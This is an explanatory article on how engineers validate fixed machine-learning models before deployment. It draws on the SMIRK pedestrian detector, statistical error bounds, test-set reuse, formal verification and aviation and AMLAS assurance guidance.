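# Validating Learned Functions Before Deployment: Supervised Learning Compared with Other Ways of Learning

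## What does it mean to validate a learned function before deployment?

In machine learning, engineers collect example data and run an algorithm that searches for a rule to fit the data, instead of writing the software's rule themselves. This method suits tasks that nobody knows how to write down as instructions, such as telling a person from a traffic cone in a camera image. The resulting rule is called a learned function because it is learned from data and, like any mathematical function, gives an output for each input.

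Mistakes by software that has learned its task often do little harm. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives the examples of a blurred photo from a smart camera, which the owner deletes, and an odd word in an automatic translation, which hardly anyone notices. In a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis, a similar error can injure someone. Developers of such systems therefore validate the software before deployment, which means gathering evidence that it does what its use requires. The strength of that evidence depends on what the software learned from and whether it has stopped learning.

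### A pedestrian detector, from images to release

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents one case from start to finish, an emergency braking system for cars called SMIRK. The group published the system's code, data and full safety argument. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and the group warns against ever putting it in a real vehicle. When its simulated radar detects an object ahead that is less than four seconds from collision, the system passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a person and some further checks agree, the car brakes. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, though the driver can still step on the pedal. It may also brake when no pedestrian is there, which can also kill and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

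The group began by writing down where the system has to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. The *Concept Paper* on machine learning, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines this domain as the operating conditions under which a learned component "is specifically designed to function as intended". SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

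Simulator scripts based on the domain generated 4,928 scenes in which one of eight human figures crosses the road or moves along it at various speeds, angles and distances. They also generated 100 scenes with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. Each image of a pedestrian came with a label, the correct output for that input, which here marks where the pedestrian is in the image. The simulator tracks the pedestrian's position, so it can produce the label automatically. With footage from a real road, people would usually have to draw boxes around pedestrians by hand.

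The group used YOLOv5s, a publicly available neural network that finds objects in images, as the detector. Such a network is a model, which EASA defines as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs". The parameters are the numbers inside the function that determine which output a given input produces, and YOLOv5s has about 7.5 million of them. To find good values for them, the training algorithm feeds images to the network, measures with a cost function how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. SMIRK's training made ten passes through the data and produced a file of about 14 megabytes. Nothing changes this file during operation, so SMIRK's detector is a fixed model, one that gives the same output for the same image throughout its service.

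A model can do well on the images it learned from and badly on others, so developers use a held-out test set, made up of examples that play no part in training or tuning, to estimate how often the finished model errs. SMIRK's test set has 208,884 images, and its human figures (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker) appear nowhere in the training data. Engineers from Infotiv, a project partner that did not help develop the model, ran the test.

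The specification required correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 metres, and the test gave 94.4%. The detector was allowed to miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and it missed one in 3.2%. Both results include a second model, an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike the training data. Without it, the pedestrian detector failed one requirement because it gave false alarms in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. The anomaly detector cut false alarms to 0.015%, but it also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The group then tested the complete braking system in 25 scripted encounters with a pedestrian. The brakes came on in all 25, but in two the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started no more than 20 metres away.

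Deployment, or release, is when the tested model goes into the system that people use. A carmaker, for example, would copy the model file into every car.

Test scores alone do not settle whether to deploy a learned function. Testing is part of the wider work of safety assurance, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* defines as all the activities and documents that justify accepting a system's risks. Engineers usually present this justification as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a safety case must be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the system runs. The safety case for SMIRK, which covers one pedestrian on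 an empty road, rests on 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

In such an argument, a test score works like one side of a contract. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires a pedestrian detection model to reach a stated level of performance, on the assumption that its inputs meet stated conditions. SMIRK's 94.4% applies to a sunny country road and doesn't show how the detector would perform at night in the rain.

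### Verification and validation

Validating a system means checking that it does what its use requires. Verification only checks the system against its written specification, which may misstate those requirements.

SMIRK has examples of the gap in both directions. One of its requirements is to recognise pedestrians in any upright pose. The group adapted this from an earlier guideline, adding the restriction to upright poses, and states that the system is not meant for people who sit or lie on the road. A detector could therefore pass every test in the specification while the car drives over someone who has fallen. That would be a failure of validation, and testing on more images of upright people would not reveal it.

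The scoring can also produce the opposite case, in which a useful detection counts as an error. The testers compared the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian with the true box, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. A result of at least 0.5 counts as a correct detection and anything lower as a false alarm. Borg and colleagues show an image in which the drawn box is much too large and scores 0.4. This counts as a false alarm, even though the box contains a pedestrian and braking would be right if that pedestrian were in the car's path. The group takes this as a reason to test the whole braking system as well as single images.

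Machine learning uses "validation" in a different sense, which causes much confusion. A "validation set" is data for tuning a model during development. SMIRK's developers set aside 27,843 labelled images for this and used them to choose the confidence level, 0.448, above which the detector reports a pedestrian. Ashmore and colleagues warn in a footnote that this kind of validation, which developers repeat throughout training to calibrate it, "differs essentially" from validation in software engineering, which is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A good score on a validation set is weak evidence of validation in the engineering sense, because the developers have already adjusted the model to that data. The SMIRK group adds to the confusion by calling its held-out test set "verification data".

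### What a model learns from

SMIRK's pedestrian detector is trained by supervised learning, in which every training example includes the correct output, or label. Developers use labels to adjust the detector's parameters during training, and testers use them to check its outputs on held-out images.

Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The algorithm looks for structure in the data, such as groups of similar records or features that most records share. SMIRK's anomaly detector was trained this way, without labels for "normal" or "strange" images. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary road scenes, it rebuilds similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error marks an image as strange.

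In self-supervised learning, the algorithm hides part of each example and learns to predict it from the rest, so the correct answers come from the data itself. A carmaker with millions of unlabelled road images could train a network to fill in blanked-out patches, then use a much smaller set of labelled images to turn it into a pedestrian detector.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trying actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and receiving a numerical reward that depends on what follows. It learns a policy, the function that chooses an action in each situation. SMIRK has no learned policy for its brakes and always applies full power. A developer could instead have an algorithm practise in the simulator, with a reward for stopping short of the pedestrian and a penalty for braking hard on an empty road. The algorithm would learn which brake pressures lead to higher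 rewards, without any examples labelled with the correct pressure.

The boundaries are soft, as EASA notes, and developers combine these methods. SMIRK itself puts a supervised and an unsupervised model side by side.

### When the learning stops

What a model learns from does not determine how long it keeps learning. People often confuse the two because the familiar supervised model is a finished product, while the word "reinforcement" suggests a machine that keeps adapting to its surroundings. Any of the four signals can be used with any of three arrangements. Developers can fix the model at release, retrain it periodically away from operation and release each version as a new fixed model, or build a system with continuing learning, whose parameters change during use. Many writers call this last arrangement "online learning" and its opposite "offline". The FAA uses "learning AI" and "learned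 AI" instead, because "online" may make readers think of the internet.

The table sets the two questions against each other. The two SMIRK models are real, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Learning signal | Fixed | Periodically retrained | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (supervised) | SMIRK's pedestrian detector | A pedestrian detector that the maker retrains every year on newly labelled road images | An estimator of stopping distance that corrects itself after every stop, with the measured distance as the label |
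| Structure in the data (unsupervised) | SMIRK's anomaly detector | A grouping of flight records that analysts rebuild each quarter to find unusual flights | An engine monitor that keeps revising its range of normal vibration in flight |
| Hidden parts of the data (self-supervised) | A network that learned to fill in patches of road images and now sits, frozen, inside a detector | The same network after retraining on a winter's footage | A predictor of pedestrians' movements that adjusts itself whenever the next camera frame arrives |
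| Reward (reinforcement) | A braking policy that learned in a simulator and no longer changes | A braking policy that goes back to the simulator after each review of near misses | A braking policy that goes on adjusting to rewards on the road |

Two corners of the table go against the usual picture. The braking policy at the bottom left was learned by trial and error, but on the road it is a function from sensor readings to brake pressure, with parameters as fixed as the pedestrian detector's. The stopping-distance estimator at the top right is supervised, but it can keep learning for the life of the car, because every stop provides a true stopping distance as a label. Its estimates therefore change as the tyres wear, and two cars that leave the factory with identical estimators will soon have different ones.

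The difference matters at release, when somebody has to approve the system on the available evidence. A fixed model will run the same function that the testers examined. Each retrained version of a model is a new release, and the FAA expects each one to go through safety assurance. A system that continues learning after release will soon overwrite the parameters that the testers examined.

Even with fixed parameters, some models are harder to test than others. A tester can check a pedestrian detector's output against a label, but a braking policy has no such labels. European guidance has started with the models that are easier to test. EASA's *Concept Paper* covers supervised learning in depth, begins to address unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for a later update. The agency's later proposal for AI rules in aviation covers supervised and unsupervised learning but again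 leaves reinforcement learning for the future, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace.

Both the row and the column of the table therefore affect what a safety engineer can show before release. In which cells can the evidence be complete by that day?

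## Why does a fixed supervised model suit testing before deployment?

Testing before deployment gives the closest to complete evidence for fixed supervised models, such as SMIRK's pedestrian detector, which are in the top-left cell of the table. Engineers can count such a model's mistakes on a held-out test set and calculate how far the measured error rate might be from the true one. The calculation takes a few lines and depends on four conditions, which a fixed supervised model usually comes close to meeting.

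### From a count of mistakes to a claim about use

Suppose a finished model f receives an input x in service, and the correct output is y. The model's true error, R, is the probability that f(x) differs from y when inputs arrive as they do in service. Observing R directly would take an endless supply of cases, so testers use n labelled cases instead. They score each case 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the average score is the measured error. If the model makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, its measured error is 2%.

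Safety engineers already work with a quantity like R. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a network's error by weighting each possible input by its probability in operation. They point out that this error equals the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. Engineers can therefore use a sound estimate of R alongside the failure rates of ordinary components in a safety calculation.

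The measured error will differ from R by chance, since one set of test cases may be easier than another. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that bounds the probability of a large difference. If the n scores are independent, the probability that the measured error and R differ by more than e is at most 2exp(−2ne²), where exp is the exponential function.

For a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01) and a 5% chance of being misled, 2exp(−0.0002n) must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,450 cases. Because the margin is squared, halving it to half a point takes four times as many cases, about 73,800.

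The remaining 95% is the "confidence" in the result, and it describes the testing method. If testers repeated the test with many fresh test sets, the measured error would differ from the true error by more than one percentage point in at most one set in twenty.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a figure of roughly 15,000 cases for the same margin and confidence, because it counts only deviations in one direction. This often suits safety testing better, since the concern is that a model will do worse in service than in the test. The textbook also gives a rougher calculation that treats the average as normally distributed and needs only 10,000 cases.

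Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every possible error rate, so it is loose when mistakes are rare. A sharper method works directly from the binomial distribution, the formula for the number of failures in n independent trials. It finds the largest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) describes this bound, due to John Langford, as "essentially perfectly tight". With 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases, the one-directional Hoeffding bound puts R below about 1.3%, and the binomial method puts it below 0.17%. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal at error rates like SMIRK's 0.1% limit on false alarms.

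### When the test finds no failures

The binomial method is simplest when the model makes no mistakes on the test cases. If the model fails on each case with probability p, it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1−p)^n. Testers look for the largest p that gives a clean run at least a 5% chance, so they set (1−p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) ≈ −3, and ln(1−p) ≈ −p for small p, so the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives the exact bound, 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.

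By this rule, supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. If exactly one case fails, the test must cover about 47,400 cases to support the same claim. Halving the claimed failure rate doubles the number of cases needed, so for very rare failures the number soon exceeds what anyone can collect.

### The four conditions

Each step of these derivations relies on something that the formulas themselves don't show.

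- The function is fixed. One unchanging f produces all n scores, so each score has the same average, R. The same f then goes into service, so R still describes the system after release.
- Testers have a way to score each output. Without a 1 or a 0 for every case there is nothing to average, and nobody can tell whether a run was clean.
- The test data are independent of the model. A model that had simply memorised the test images would score perfectly on them and could be guessing everywhere else. Its scores would no longer average R.
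- The test data come from the conditions of use, one independent case at a time. R refers to inputs as they arrive in service, so cases from elsewhere estimate a different error rate. The step from 1−p to (1−p)^n also multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the cases are independent of one another.

SMIRK's test set shows how much the last of these matters. If all 208,884 images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. But many of the images are successive frames of one pedestrian crossing the road, and a detector that misses one frame will probably miss the next. If the eight human figures had equal shares of the 4,928 scenes, the three in the test set account for about 1,850. Treating each scene as a single case widens the margin to about 3 points, more than the 1.4 points by which the detector cleared its 93% requirement. A binomial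 calculation would narrow that to about 1 point. Frames within a scene differ, so the real margin lies somewhere between 0.3 and 3 points. A script also determined how often each speed and angle occurs, so the 94.4% is an average over the script's mix of scenes rather than over real traffic.

Testers sometimes depart from the conditions of use on purpose. According to Ashmore and colleagues, a test set may include cases deliberately chosen to demonstrate a particular point. For example, a tester might add fifty images of pedestrians half hidden by a signpost. This is a good way to find faults, but the overall score then no longer estimates R. Such cases need a separate tally, or weights that restore their true frequency.

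### Why supervised learning fits

None of the four conditions concerns training, and the formulas have no term for the learning algorithm, the number of parameters or the kind of signal the model learned from. *Dive into Deep Learning* starts its derivation with a fixed classifier "without worrying about how it was obtained". A rule that an engineer wrote by hand and a network with 7.5 million parameters both need 18,450 test cases for a margin of one point. A policy learned from reward would need the same number, if someone could mark each output right or wrong and collect independent cases from the policy's conditions of use.

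Supervised learning has an advantage because developers already prepare much of what the test needs when they set up training. To train with labels, they have to state the task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as an image and the boxes around the people in it. Bensalem and colleagues call the performance specification for this kind of task relatively straightforward, since it is a limit on the error rate. They note that for control tasks, developers have to translate the safety requirement into reward signals.

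The model is also scored against the labels, so the scores are only as good as the labels. If two labellers would draw the box around an object in different places, part of the measured error is their disagreement, which training cannot remove.

Finally, developers can split a labelled collection and reserve part of it for testing. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, requires test data to be disjoint from the data used for learning. Disjoint sets can still be too similar. If alternate frames of one video went into training and testing, each test image would be nearly identical to a training image. SMIRK reduces this problem by using separate human figures for testing.

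A fixed model's test result applies to the released product only if nothing that affects the output changes after the test. If developers retrain on the whole collection after a successful test, so as not to waste the labelled test images, they release a function that nobody has tested and have no unseen images left to test it on. Rounding the parameters so that the network fits a cheaper chip also creates a new function. The change in error may be tiny, but the original test doesn't measure it.

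### What happens when developers reuse the test set

The calculation so far covers one model and one test. In practice, developers try many models, and if they run them all on the same test set and keep the best one, its score will be partly luck.

If the developers settled on all 1,000 candidate models before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one gets a misleading score is at most the sum of the individual chances, 2,000exp(−2ne²). Keeping this sum at 5% with a one-point margin takes ln(40,000)/0.0002 cases, or about 53,000, compared with 18,450 for one model. The test set less than triples because its required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

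The problem is worse when developers use each score to design the next model, because the models then depend on the test data. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a result showing that, in the worst case, this can inflate the i-th score by an amount on the order of √(i/N), where N is the number of test cases. With 10,000 test cases, the 100th score could be inflated by ten percentage points, give or take a constant factor.

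Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that an ordinary-looking procedure can have a similar effect. They generated a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each, giving every example 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can beat 50% on such data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%. The analyst had previously used that set only to check single attributes, which many people would consider good practice.

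The group's remedy is a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the developer's access to the held-out data. It compares each submitted model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with random noise added to the comparison, the algorithm returns the training figure. The developer then learns only that the model has not overfitted, that is, merely fitted the peculiarities of its training data. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the held-out figure plus noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.

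Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on questions that reveal overfitting as a weakness and proposes an alternative. For a safety engineer, the constants are a more immediate obstacle. With 1,000 questions, a one-point margin and 95% confidence, the published theorem requires more than 170 million held-out cases, even with the smallest budget for questions that reveal overfitting. The experiment worked with far fewer because it used looser settings than the proof requires. For a single figure in a safety case, a fresh test set needs far fewer cases than the theorem does.

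Researchers disagree about how often reusing a test set does harm in practice. Much of the evidence comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests where entrants see their scores on one test set and organisers judge final entries on another. An earlier paper by Dwork's group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), stated that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred Kaggle contests found little overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that thousands of papers had used. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the ranking of models stayed remarkably consistent on the new ImageNet data, which surprised the researchers.

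In the largest direct experiment, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, then compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on test data. The two scored the same in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, nearly always because they were the same model, but in only 13% of runs on a paraphrase task. Choosing on the test set inflated the score by a statistically significant amount on every benchmark, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the data used for tuning in about 60% of the runs it analysed.

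These results are reassuring for researchers who want to know which of two models is better, but a safety case usually needs the error rate itself. Fregonara and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet one, even though the ranking of the models held. They attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images (distribution shift) rather than to test-set reuse. A detector that must reach 93% accuracy could still rank first after such a fall but no longer meet its requirement.

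Reusing a test set may cause more overfitting in safety work than on benchmarks like ImageNet, where the effect has been mild. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers the number of possible answers as one explanation for that mild effect. An ImageNet model chooses among 1,000 categories, while a detector that only separates pedestrians from background has far fewer. The safe course is to tune on validation data, keep the test set for the end, and correct for every model evaluated on it.

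### Bounds computed from training data

Labelled test data are expensive, and learning theorists have long tried to bound a model's true error from its training data alone. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly, because training selects the function for doing well on those examples. A valid bound has to hold simultaneously for every function that training might have selected, and a neural network can represent infinitely many.

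The classic solution is to measure the flexibility of the whole class of functions by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples that its functions can label in every possible way. With m training examples, the gap between true and training error is at most on the order of √(d/m), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Leboeuf and colleagues note that no general bound based on the VC dimension can shrink faster than √(d/m).

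The theorem holds for modern networks, but its bound is too loose for an engineer to use. The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. For a detector with 7.5 million parameters, bringing √(d/m) down to 0.01 would take about 75 billion labelled images, ignoring constants. *Dive into Deep Learning* puts the requirement for deep networks at "perhaps trillions or more", although in practice such networks often generalise well from thousands of examples.

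Training-data bounds do better on small, simple models. Leboeuf and colleagues developed theirs for decision trees and lists of rules, which people can read and whose VC dimension can be calculated or approximated. Their bound almost always limits the error rate to below 100%, even with only 100 examples. They also show that theory can be misleading at practical sample sizes. One well-known bound has a better theoretical rate than Vapnik's older one, but it becomes tighter only when the number of examples exceeds the VC dimension by a factor of about 10 to the power 335.

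Another approach, sample compression, bounds the error of models that can be reconstructed from a small part of their training data. The remaining examples serve almost as a test set, with a correction for the choice of which examples to keep. This use of nearly held-out data makes the bounds tight, and Leboeuf and colleagues consider them nearly as tight as one could hope.

The advantage of a training-data bound such as the VC bound is that it covers every function in the class, so developers can choose any of them without weakening the bound. But a bound on a test result covers only the models that the testers counted when calculating it.

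### Formal verification

Both kinds of evidence so far are statistical and leave some chance of error. Formal verification proves mathematically that a fixed network has a stated property for every input in a given region, including those never tested.

The most common property is local robustness. A tester takes one image that the network classifies correctly and allows each pixel to change by up to a small amount, ε. The property holds if no permitted combination of changes alters the classification. Even a small image has too many combinations to test one by one.

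Many verification tools work with ranges instead. The tool starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each neuron's output can take. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for any other answer, the tool has proved the property. The calculated ranges are overestimates, and the excess tends to accumulate from layer to layer. If they are too wide to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases, for example one where a certain neuron is active and one where it is not, and recalculates the ranges for each. The number of cases can double with every split, so large networks are hard to verify. The tool ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

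An annual competition shows what researchers currently try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 sets of problems, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The previous year's competition had 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The sizes below are those of the 2026 problems, some of which were chosen to test the tools' limits.

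| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about the advice over ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, consistent trends and expected output ranges |
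| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

Verification is most useful for networks like the collision-avoidance ones, which have only five inputs. Engineers can write a requirement for a whole region of flight conditions and prove that the network meets it throughout that region. They can't do this for networks that take camera images, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make up a pedestrian. The requirement can cover only images that differ slightly from a particular photograph.

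Proposers also simplify networks to make them feasible to verify. The competition's object detector comes from the same YOLO family as SMIRK's, but it has a much smaller core network and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In a problem set on sentence classification, the network to verify has about 4,000 parameters and receives 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence. The proof does not cover the language model. The 138-million-parameter classifier is much larger than SMIRK's detector, but it accounts for only 18 of the questions. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

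A proof also depends on the tool being correct and on the function being exactly the one in service. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one set of its problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that a result very close to the boundary between two answers can change with the software that runs the network. The first of the four conditions therefore applies to proofs in a stricter form.

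Bensalem and colleagues conclude that statistical validation is necessary wherever a problem is too large for formal verification. Kaulen and colleagues report that one of the competition's tools, NNV from Vanderbilt University, includes a method that scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Testers can also combine proof with testing. A proof of local robustness covers only one image and its close variants, so it doesn't show how the network will classify the next pedestrian. But a tester can run the verifier on a random sample of labelled images from the conditions of use and score each one 0 if the answer is correct and provably robust, and 1 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality applies to these scores as it does to ordinary mistakes. At the 100 seconds per image that the competition allowed for several image classifiers, a sample of 18,450 would take up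 to about three weeks on one machine.

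## How do safety methods and aviation regulators put this into practice?

A safety case needs more evidence than a measured error rate or a proof. For conventional aircraft software, detailed standards specify what else is needed, but they rely on tracing every piece of code to a requirement, which engineers cannot do for a learned function. Safety researchers and regulators have been working on replacements, starting with supervised models that stop learning before release.

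### Why tracing code to requirements stops working

Aircraft developers write requirements for the whole aircraft, use them to derive requirements for each system, and use those to derive requirements for each item, which is a single piece of software or hardware. At every step they explain how the lower-level requirements together achieve the higher-level one. They then test each item first, then each system, and finally the whole aircraft.

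Part of SMIRK would suit this method. The system passes an image to the pedestrian detector when an object is less than four seconds from collision, and an engineer can point to the line of code that checks this threshold. No such line exists for the requirement to recognise pedestrians in any upright pose. That behaviour depends on 7.5 million parameters, and nobody can say which of them deal with pose.

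The FAA writes in its roadmap that in a learned function "those links are broken". Designers can't derive detailed requirements for the inside of a neural network, because the network takes their place. But once the parameters are final, the program that multiplies and adds with them is ordinary software, and engineers can trace it to the definition of the model. The FAA therefore plans to treat the model, a mathematical function, separately from its implementation in software and hardware.

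Other standard checks also lose their value. Testers of conventional software record which branches of the code their tests run, because an unused branch points to a missing test or to code that nobody asked for. A neural network puts every image through the same layers of arithmetic, so a single image can achieve full coverage without showing how the network will handle the next one. Engineers also list the ways each part could fail and trace the effects through the system, but the FAA warns that with a learned function, anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

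The FAA and NASA are exploring a more general framework based on three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the developers have described the right behaviour, and correctness means that the product behaves as described. Innocuity means that anything else the product does causes no unacceptable harm. A held-out test set mainly provides evidence of correctness. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. One reason is that engineers can trace hand-written code to requirements and delete any code that serves none, but they cannot do this with a network's parameters.

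### Six stages for a stop-sign detector

Researchers at the University of York developed a replacement, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which the SMIRK group used to build its safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the full method. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a camera-based stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

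Teams work through the six stages of AMLAS alongside development, often returning to an earlier stage. Each stage has a template argument with a main claim (for example, that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment), smaller claims that support it, and blanks for the evidence. Together, the completed templates form the safety case. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

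The team begins with scoping, which means working out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, without mentioning any machine learning metric. For stop signs, they might take the number that a careful and competent human driver would miss in 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of signs along the way. The result is an acceptable probability of missing a sign. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the engineers then calculate how many detections the car needs, and from how far away, to stop without braking hard. The example arrives at three requirements:

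- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures must be judged alongside the rest of the car's design. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one about every three seconds, so the software that controls the brakes has to wait for several detections before it acts. The same 95% score can also result from failures with very different consequences. A car travelling at 20 metres a second records about 120 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. A detector that misses six of those frames for every sign scores 95% and is probably harmless, but one that completely misses one sign in twenty also scores 95% over all frames, and it sends the car through junctions without stopping.

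Scoping produces documents rather than test results. They describe the system and its surroundings, list the requirements, and explicitly state the assumption that the earlier hazard analysis was right. The surroundings can affect a system in ways a developer might overlook. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which depend on how full its wards are.

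In the requirements stage, the engineers turn these needs into quantities they can calculate for a model. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This common score for object detectors combines the share of real signs the model detects, the share of its detections that are real signs, and how well its boxes overlap with the true ones. For robustness, the model must reach the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden.

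One score now stands for three safety requirements, so a model can pass without meeting all of them. For example, a model that found only 92% of the signs in the test frames but made no false detections would score about 0.92 and pass, although the original requirement was 95%. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect engineers to justify the threshold against all three requirements. For position, they suggest using distances calculated from video to show that a box too inaccurate to count as correct in the score also places the sign too far out in metres. A safety argument also needs to show the reverse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out lowers the score. The evidence from this stage is either an expert review or a simulation that tests whether the car stays safe when the component only just meets its requirements.

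Data partly specify what a learned function should do, so they have their own stage and requirements. The data should be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete, meaning that they cover every condition in the robustness requirement. Completeness is hard to achieve. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, concealment and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations, less any that cannot occur.

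The example also includes realistic compromises. The car will drive in the UK, but the images come from Germany, so staff have to remove those with signs that British roads don't use. The images were taken with a different camera from the car's, with the same resolution and comparable performance. Heavy rain is too rare in the collection, so the developers add synthetic images of it. Warning signs for particular animals are also rare, so the developers merge them into one class. The test data therefore differ somewhat from the conditions of use, and the team has to record why it considers the data good enough.

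The team divides the data into development data for training and tuning, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data, which it manages independently of the developers. In the learning stage, the developers log each decision and the reason for it. They choose a detector from the YOLO family, like SMIRK's, and start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Because training involves chance, repeated runs produce many different models, several of which meet the requirements on the internal test data. The developers pick a model for which no other candidate misses fewer signs without making more false detections. Because they select it by its internal test results, those results partly reflect luck, so the verification data must play no part in the choice.

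Verification starts once the developers consider a model fit for release. Testers look for difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, and alter existing images where they can't obtain images of real cases. According to Paterson and colleagues, verification data need not be balanced or complete and tends to contain more than the usual share of problem cases. To estimate the error rate in service, testers therefore need a separate sample from ordinary driving.

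Fog is particularly difficult for this car's sensors, so the testers examine it further with DeepCert, a tool that combines testing with formal verification. They add simulated fog of increasing density to the verification images and find the point at which the score drops below 0.90. In the example's illustrative plot, this happens at 0.5 on the density scale. The tool can also prove that fog below a certain density won't cause a wrong classification for the images in the set. If the car will never meet denser fog in normal operation, and the simulated fog affects images as real fog does, the engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough.

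The final stage is deployment, when the model moves to the car's own computer. In the example, this computer needs a lighter software library that stores the parameters with less precision. This changes the function, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on the new hardware. They also log their assumptions about the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive, and plan how to monitor those assumptions in service. Every later update goes through the same stage.

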